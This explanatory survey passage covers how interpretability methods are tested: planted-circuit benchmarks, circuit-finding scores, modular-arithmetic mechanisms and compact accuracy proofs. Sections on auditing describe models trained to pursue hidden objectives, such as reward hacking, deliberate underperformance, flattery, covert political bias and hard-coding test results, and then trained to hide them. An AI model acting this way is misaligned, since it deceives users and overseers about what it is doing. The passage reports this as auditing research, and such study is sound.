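Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a single matrix that compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions while every other weight stays fixed. The compressed networks dropped features that the program didn't need and made less important features share directions, as real networks are thought to do. But Gupta and colleagues note that the idle components stay at zero.

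### Training a network to keep the circuit

InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues built, contains 86 transformers that got their weights from training but have a planted circuit. The compiled network serves as the plan. The researchers assign each of its working components to a component of a new, randomly initialised network, which has extra attention heads that the plan doesn't use. They then train the new network with three kinds of loss:

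| Loss | What the researchers swap | Output they train towards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Nothing | The right answer |
| Interchange | A planned component's activation, taken from a second input | Whatever the compiled network outputs after the same swap |
| Strictness | An unplanned component's activation, taken from a second input | The right answer to the original input |

The first two losses come from an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues added the third. An invented example shows why the third is needed. Suppose a network should output $3x+2$ and the plan gives the whole calculation to component A. A outputs $3x+2$, but two unplanned components, B and C, output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. B and C cancel, so the network's output is always correct. If we run it on $x=1$ and swap in A's activation from $x=4$, the output is 14, as the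 plan predicts, so the interchange loss does not penalise the network. If we instead swap in B's activation from $x=4$, the output becomes $5+4-1=8$ when it should have stayed at 5, and the strictness loss penalises this.

Without the strictness loss, several unplanned components had large effects on the output. The researchers trained the 16 networks in their evaluation until, on validation data, all planned swaps gave the compiled network's answer and all unplanned swaps left the answer unchanged. The weights also looked much more natural. On the running-fraction task, their divergence from an ordinary network's weights was 0.16.

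GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs behind the collection, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing set. Even a badly written program compiles into a network with a known circuit, so using GPT-4 here doesn't make the test depend on a language model's judgment. The last network has 6 layers with 4 heads each and contains a simplified IOI circuit, which detects the repeated name, passes that information on, and raises the logits of the other names. Training a network usually took between one and eight hours on one GPU.

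### How well the answer is known

Training makes the network more natural but the answer less certain. Swapping an unplanned component or replacing it with its average almost never changed the output, but zeroing it sometimes did. In one network, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median unplanned component changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 93% for the median planned one. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, but they note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

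The running-fraction network gives a clearer reason for doubt. Swapping or averaging any one unplanned component changed the network's answer at most 9% of the time. Replacing all of them with their averages at once moved every output by more than 0.05. About 84% of outputs stayed within 0.25 of the original, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Together, the unplanned components must carry information about the text, because averaging them would have changed nothing if they had contributed only a constant.

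For the 16 original networks, the strictness loss was computed by swapping only one unplanned component at a time, so these components could compensate for one another. The plan therefore only approximates what those networks compute, and results on them measure how well a method recovers the plan. For 69 networks added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the unplanned components together, which discourages such compensation.

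### Circuit-finding methods against the known answer

Most automatic methods give every connection a score for how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Researchers compare the scores with the known answer using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{true}} > \text{score}_{\text{false}})$$

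A perfect method gets 1 and a guess gets 0.5. Gupta and colleagues tested these methods on their 16 networks:

- ACDC patches connections one by one and removes those that make little difference.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what each patch would do, which is much faster.
- EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement.
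- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while keeping its behaviour. One version masks components and another masks connections.

ACDC did best on the planted circuits, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. It beat the component version of subnetwork probing in about 74% of pairings of their scores, and ordinary EAP in 91%. In an earlier comparison that relied partly on circuits found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally well.

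Some of this difference may come from how the known answer was built into the networks. The researchers found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained until every swap gave the right answer. That would put methods that rely on gradients, such as EAP and subnetwork probing, at a disadvantage for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put planted and ordinary networks in the same benchmark. They trained their own network with a planted IOI circuit and also tested methods on four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so there they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. With $f(k)$ as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, one of their scores is

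$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

which is 0 if the circuit behaves like the full model at every size. Some of the results were:

| Method | Planted IOI circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
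| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching every connection is the exact calculation that EAP approximates. It came first on GPT-2 and last on the planted network, where it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly there because it is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither reason explains why it did so well on GPT-2.

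The other methods also rank very differently in the two columns. Across all ten methods in the study, excluding the random scores, the rank correlation between the columns is about −0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The columns differ in both the network and the measure, so either could explain this.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to the same 16 planted networks, which helps separate these explanations. They ranked eight methods, including two versions of their own, by how well they recovered the true connections and by how faithful their circuits were. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. This suggests that faithfulness is a decent guide to the truth on planted networks, and that the disagreement in MIB probably comes more from the difference between the networks. However, ten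 methods and eight methods are small samples, and the two rankings sometimes disagreed. For example, the component version of subnetwork probing found more faithful circuits than Tan and colleagues' own method but was considerably worse at finding the true connections.

The second track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests methods for locating a variable inside a network's activations. It uses ordinary models, not ones built with a known answer, so it scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy, which a map can inflate. DAS, which trains a rotation of the activations, generally did best, and SAE features were no better than the raw numbers in the activation. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B's additions, accuracy averaged over the layers was 54% for DAS, 47% for selecting raw numbers, and 38% for selecting SAE features.

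Newer work on circuits has focused on the ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and several improved on the best earlier scores. None of the five entries in the main results has a score for the planted circuit, so we don't know whether these methods also find more of the true connections.

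### What a high score means

The scores in Tan and colleagues' experiment look excellent. When they reran five existing methods on 16 planted networks, 15 of which came from InterpBench, the best had a median AUROC of 0.98. They also asked a question closer to what a researcher wants to know. If each method may return no more connections than the true circuit has, how many of those it returns are right (precision), and how many of the true ones does it find (recall)? The medians were:

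| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods missed about 40% of the true connections in small networks that do one task each. AUROC can be high despite this because true connections are rare. The median circuit here has 5.7% of the network's connections. In a network with 1,000 connections, that would be 57 true and 943 false. With an AUROC of 0.95, a true connection ranks below 5% of the false ones on average, or about 47, which is almost as many as there are true connections in total.

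The ranking of the methods also depends on how they are scored, even though the correct answer is known. Calculating the AUROC from ten circuit sizes, as MIB does, puts EAP-IG first. Calculating it from every possible threshold, as in the table, puts ACDC first. EAP, which did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation, does well here.

Planted circuits also allow researchers to score methods that never intervene on the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression. With $X$ as the matrix of recorded activations, they look for the weights $A$ that minimise

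$$\|X - A^{\top}X\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the connections that survive are the proposed circuit. By itself, this is only evidence of association. But on the InterpBench networks, the method found circuits about as close to the true ones as EAP and EAP-IG did, with much less computation.

That success may not carry over to a language model. Gupta and colleagues say that their training makes the unplanned components constant on the task's inputs, or at least encourages this. If so, most components whose activations vary are in the circuit, so correlations among them are a good guide to it. In a full language model, most components vary for reasons unrelated to any one task.

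Tan and colleagues also use the planted answers as training data. They train a graph neural network to predict the known circuits of 25 planted networks, then apply it to new ones. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on the 16 test networks. Training on planted networks makes their realism even more important, because the method can learn whatever is peculiar to them. InterpBench is also the basis of a benchmark for AI agents that look for circuits, so the same peculiarities could affect how researchers assess those agents.

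### Twenty-one failures in thirty

To get more planted networks, Tan and colleagues took 30 more programs from TracrBench and used the InterpBench procedure to train a transformer for each. They then reloaded each network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on inputs it had not seen. Twenty-one did not. Another program took too long to compile for the check, which left eight usable networks.

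The procedure had worked for the 59 TracrBench programs already in the collection, many of which were simple, such as cubing every number in a list, so the easiest programs may already have been taken. Even so, the method was designed to plant a chosen mechanism by training, and its 70% failure rate on short programs suggests that this is still difficult. The check also covers only behaviour, so a network could pass it and still do part of the computation outside the planned circuit, as the running-fraction network apparently does.

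The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 InterpBench networks that Tan and colleagues considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others at the level of detail used for scoring. This is probably because so many of the programs change each number on its own. Cubing a number and taking its sine need different lookup tables but only one MLP layer each, so the connections are identical. An average over all 86 networks would count a few easy circuits many times.

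### Hidden behaviours in large models

These networks are all tiny. Auditors of commercial models want to know whether a model has a hidden aim, so other researchers have trained large models to have one and asked people or AI agents to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. In a similar exercise run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't tell which ones were doing so.

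People can't replay these games once they know the hidden objective, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models for agents to investigate, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

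The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown it. Because the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder training used only replies that concealed the behaviour, and the stronger training also penalised replies that revealed it. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

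The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
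| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were text-based and did not use the network's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, and SAE features were occasionally useful. Without an extra tool, the agent discovered one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 8 runs when it could follow up on SAE features about governance and regulation, in 14 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

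Agents often failed even when they had relevant evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features pointed to the format of competition problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw text tool without a helper, agents never used it. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed, which misled the agent. The results therefore depend on both the tool and the agent's skill in using it, and a better agent could change how the tools rank.

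An LLM judge decided whether a guess matched. This is much easier than deciding whether an explanation of a neuron is good, because the judge only has to say whether the guess means the same thing as a written answer. The judge can still make mistakes. In one case, agents mistook a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation for one that tries to please its users, and a lenient judge might accept that. With ten guesses, an agent can also be right by luck, since a list of common faults will sometimes include the right one. Both problems should affect all the tools about equally, so the comparisons between tools are more reliable than the percentages.

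Sheshadri and colleagues also relied on a model's judgment earlier, when they checked that the planting had worked. An LLM judge rated each model's replies in 50 scenarios, and they counted a rating of at least 5 out of 10 as showing the behaviour. Llama may also have faults that nobody planted, and an agent that correctly reported one of these but missed the planted behaviour would fail the test.

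### From planted to natural

In a compiled network, we know which connections belong to the circuit, so we can compare a method's list with the true list without a judge. This makes planted circuits one of the cleanest independent checks available. But success only shows that the method works on planted circuits. To use it on networks without them, we have to trust that those networks are similar in whatever made the method succeed.

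There is some evidence that strictly trained networks resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, strictly trained and ordinary networks for the same tasks. At each setting, they removed whatever ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for the strictly trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for the ordinary ones, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. But the ordinary networks were small and trained on a single task, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

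A comparison on the IOI task is less encouraging. The researchers swapped each component's activation and counted how often the answer changed. In the planted network, the median was 99% for components inside the circuit and zero for those outside. In GPT-2 small, the median was 1.4% for components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 0.8% for the others, excluding the first MLP layer, whose status is unclear. Swapping some components outside that circuit changed the answer more often than swapping some inside it.

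Much of this difference comes directly from the training. The strictness loss penalises anything outside the plan that affects the answer, so it tends to remove the backup heads and parallel routes that make GPT-2 hard to interpret. It also gives the network one intended circuit, whereas researchers have found many different sets of connections in GPT-2 that can do the task. A method that reliably finds the one right answer in a planted network may therefore be solving a problem that doesn't arise in natural networks.

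Gupta and colleagues defend their benchmark by arguing that a planted network is an easy case. If a method can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task, they argue, it won't give faithful results in the largest models, so failing the test is informative even if passing it isn't. That is a sensible way to use the benchmark, and the modest recall of the best methods is a reason for caution about the circuits they report in larger models. But the argument assumes that planted networks are easier in every respect, and the small gradients in the InterpBench networks suggest they aren't. Patching every connection failed on the planted IOI circuit but produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2. Discarding it after the first result would have been a mistake, unless faithfulness is a poor guide in GPT-2, which is possible.

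For hidden behaviours, AuditBench tests more directly whether results transfer, because it plants the same 14 behaviours in the same base model in different ways. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. The tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but with the stronger concealment training they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than no tool.

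Having the model continue raw text, with a helper, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group of models. Those models had learned their behaviour by reading documents, and they tended to reproduce what they had read when continuing a document, so the tool was detecting how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. If results don't carry over from one way of planting a behaviour to another, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a behaviour that developed by itself.

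Sheshadri and colleagues recognise that their models may be unrealistically easy test cases. They cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a behaviour that emerged over the whole of training might be spread more widely. But Sheshadri's team also trained the models to hide their behaviours, and an accidental fault might be easier to find because the model was not trained to conceal it. The models could therefore be easier or harder to check than real cases, and there is no known correction for this bias.

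They recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. This would expose tools that depend on one kind of planting, but not tools that depend on something all planted behaviours share, such as having been added to a finished model in a short burst of extra training.

Some evidence could come from faults that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic found faulty training data after early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Such cases are rare, and developers usually learn the cause only after a long investigation. But once the cause is known, researchers could test whether other tools find it in the same model.

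## Mechanisms a person can read and a proof can bound

Researchers know how a planted circuit works because they put it there. For a few small networks trained in the ordinary way, they have worked out the mechanism precisely enough to write it as a formula and compare the formula with the weights. The best-known example is a network that adds.

### Adding by turning through angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, the answer for 100 and 20 is 7, since 120 − 113 = 7.

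The network works like a clock too, except that it has five of them. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 1 to a number moves it $k/113$ of a full turn. The values of $k$ that the network uses, its key frequencies, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle the calculation has three steps:

1. The first weight matrix converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
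2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle.
3. The last weight matrices compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$. The logit of $c$ is the weighted sum of these cosines over the five circles.

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the angles of $a$ and $b$ on a circle, step 2 relies on an identity from school trigonometry (there is a matching one for the sine):

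$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when $c$ is the correct remainder.

On the circle with $k=14$, the number 100 lies at 140.2° and 20 lies at 172.0°. The angles add up to 312.2°, which is where 7 lies. The identity gives the same position: $(-0.768)(-0.990) - (0.640)(0.139) \approx 0.67$, the cosine of 312.2°. But 15 lies only about 3° away from 7 on this circle and would score 0.998, so one circle barely separates the two answers. The other four circles do. If all five counted equally, which is a simplification, three of the candidates would score as follows:

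| Candidate answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The weights and activations fit this account closely. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

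Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. They wrote the logits as a combination of waves in $a$ and $b$ and deleted some of the waves. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP layer's activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

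Replacing the network's logits with the formula's output cut the loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the formula does addition better than the network. The network therefore also contains something that the formula leaves out and that slightly hurts its answers. This would matter to an auditor, because the formula describes what the network does well but not everything it does. Anyone can still check the formula by computing its output and subtracting it from the logits, without having to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

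The researchers also used the mechanism to find something that tests of behaviour had missed. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, then failed on new ones for thousands of passes through the data, then quite suddenly got them right, a pattern called grokking. Measurements based on the key frequencies showed the adding mechanism forming between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they say they could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

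### The same circles, a different algorithm

A network can have circles in its first weight matrix without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention weights, so it could not use its attention heads to multiply. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the clock method, which adds angles.

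The other network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds which slice that point falls in. On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°, and their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at 15° and 195°. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies on the same line. Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on this line.

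The two methods predict different logits. For one circle they are:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3, because the midpoint of 10 and 3 is close to the centre. A network using the pizza method should give a much weaker answer to 10 + 3 than to 6 + 7, unlike one using the clock method. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre, so the pizza method gives no way to distinguish their sums.

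Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with constant attention. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. If they had tried only the clock formula, 75% might have looked like a reasonable success. Barez and colleagues estimated 60–80% for a typical published circuit.

Ablating a circle could not have shown which algorithm a network used, since it damages either kind of network. The researchers needed a second hypothesis and a measurement for which the two hypotheses predicted different results. They worked out what each formula implies for the gradients, and compared sums that have the same answer but differ in the distance between the inputs. They also found networks with neither algorithm, and some with several imperfect copies of the pizza method running in parallel. The constant-attention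 network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. Gradually changing a network's width or attention strength produced a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes image-generating networks that do modular addition with the same trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the variants found in different networks are instances of one more abstract algorithm. In the earlier studies it reviews, networks with a single MLP layer used about $n/2$ frequencies for arithmetic modulo $n$, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

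Multiplication modulo a prime had seemed much harder to read, because networks that learned it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers measured the frequencies. The usual frequency analysis suits addition, where the natural step is to add one, but in multiplication the natural step is to multiply by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, adding the exponents shows that their product is the ninth power. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals the third power, 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. When the numbers are put in the order of these powers, the network's weights use only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding exponents that wrap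 around like the hours on a clock.

Changing the coordinates until a hypothesis fits is risky, because the flexible alignment maps found algorithms in untrained networks. The change of coordinates here is much safer because the rules of arithmetic fix it in advance and it has no adjustable numbers that could learn the task.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it makes possible

Someone still had to decide that 95% of the variance was good enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that depends less on personal judgment. An explanation is good if it yields a shorter proof of a tighter lower bound on the network's accuracy.

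Their networks read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer. With $f(t)$ equal to 1 if the network is right on the sequence $t$ and 0 if it is wrong, the theorem to prove is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t)] \ge b$$

where the average runs over all sequences and $b$ should be as close as possible to the true accuracy.

You can always prove a network's exact accuracy, without understanding the network, by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. Here that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million. With eight numbers instead of four it would take about 281 trillion, and text has far too many possible inputs. At the other extreme, "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no computation but is uninformative. Understanding the network helps you prove useful bounds with less computation than running every input.

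The networks turned out to use a simple method, in which the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 50, 20, 7 and 33, the head gives practically all its attention to 50. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head gives 50 only about 53% of its attention, so the answer is right by a small margin. A proof has to show that the unexplained parts of the network can't make the answer wrong in cases this close.

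Gross and colleagues handle the unexplained parts by assuming the worst. Their proofs replace each one with whichever value does the most damage. They wrote 102 proof strategies, ran them on 151 trained networks, and checked the approach on another 604 networks with inputs of other lengths. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
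|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct route from input to output separately, so that only sequences with at most three different numbers need checking | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-route matrices | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications, with a cruder limit on their error | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

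Separating the three parts made the proof take about four million times less computation than running every input, and loosened the bound by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation was only 16-fold and loosened the bound by another 25 points. In general, shorter proofs used more understanding of the mechanism and gave looser bounds. Bounds were tighter when the interpretation was more faithful to the network. For example, one group of strategies treats attention as if it depended on a single direction, the size of the number. In networks where that was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds.

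The bounds loosen because a proof may combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a margin is the sum of two quantities, which are 0 and 10 on one input and 10 and 0 on another (invented numbers). The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each quantity separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. If we first move the part of the second quantity that varies with the input into the first, neither quantity varies and the proof guarantees 10. This trick raised the bound for the third strategy in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

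So a low bound alone doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong or the proof is clumsy. A high bound is much less ambiguous. Some false hypotheses earned perfect scores under causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, but a valid proof can't guarantee more accuracy than the network has, however wrong the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging mechanistic explanations, credits the method for rewarding accuracy and simplicity together.

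Small errors are a more serious problem. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and replacing each with a simple approximation causes little error in practice. But a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. A modern language model has dozens of layers in which errors could build up, so this obstacle may matter more than any shortage of explanations. The researchers also say that their proofs gave them no new insight into the networks.

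### Predicting accuracy without running examples

One way around the problem is to give up the guarantee and ask for a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, takes this approach. In its view, explaining a network amounts to estimating its loss or accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying the network on examples. The estimate has to compete with sampling. If a network's true accuracy is $p$ and we test it on $n$ random inputs, the average squared error of the result is

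$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

An accuracy of 95.3% measured on 10,000 inputs has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some method of reasoning from the weights, given suitable hints about the network, can always do at least as well with the same amount of computing.

Sampling measures ordinary accuracy reliably and with little compute, so a method that beats it would be most useful for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. An estimate derived from the weights might reveal the risk without testing an input that causes a failure, and ARC lists estimating low probabilities as one of the intended uses.

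ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a set of networks for practising this, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Many of them read a sequence of random numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second largest. The smallest that ARC discusses reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. ARC wrote an ideal version by hand, with two memory cells. After the first number, the cells hold $\max(x_0,0)$ and $\max(-x_0,0)$, and after the second they hold $\max(x_1-x_0,0)$ and $\max(x_0-x_1,0)$. If the numbers are 0.3 and then 1.2, the cells end at 0.9 and 0, and the output weights turn this into "position 0".

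The trained version has 10 parameters and is slightly less tidy. ARC analysed its behaviour region by region and calculated that it should fail on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC also measures how surprising the network's performance remains after the explanation. Here the total is about 40 bits, roughly what training had to specify to get the network right, so ARC considers the network fully understood. Checking regions one by one stops working in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially.

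| Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 99.99% | Complete; far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete; roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 95.3% | Partial; no competitive estimate |

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and has 16 memory cells, five of which ARC's researchers could interpret. Some of these five hold the largest number so far with one position left out. This is useful because, if the omitted position held the largest number, the cell holds the second largest. The researchers built a larger network by hand that used this principle and was 99% accurate. But in the original network, most of the other 11 cells have dense connections that nobody has matched to the idea, and the errors from treating small weights as zero add up. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major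 breakthrough.

Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk about the same networks. ARC considers understanding these networks practically a precondition for fully understanding large language models, because language models easily do the tasks the networks were trained on.

ARC's standard requires no judge, because each estimate is compared with the network's measured accuracy. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the network's weights many times and averages the squared error over the altered copies. The standard is much stricter than a faithfulness score because it requires an estimate of the network's overall performance, including its mistakes, and a circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour doesn't provide one.

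### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof can also remove the need to trust whoever wrote it. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a small program called the checker verifies that each step follows from fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, an essay on the future of software verification, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again. A successful check means almost the same thing even if the model is confused or dishonest.

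Proofs checked by machine can already be far too long for people to read, and nobody needs to read them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days and Lean accepted. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported machine-checked proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of those proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

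These proofs concern ordinary software and explain nothing about neural networks, but they are evidence that writing proofs now takes much less work. Two of the people behind them, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, also led the work on compact proofs. A compact proof consists of a general argument and a calculation, and easier proof-writing would help with the argument. The argument shows that, for any network of a given design, a certain program never outputs an accuracy higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues proved this on paper. The calculation runs that program on one network's weights. A language model could write the argument for a proof assistant to check, once for all networks of that design. It would still need to find an argument in which the small errors don't make the bound useless, and the calculation would still grow with the network.

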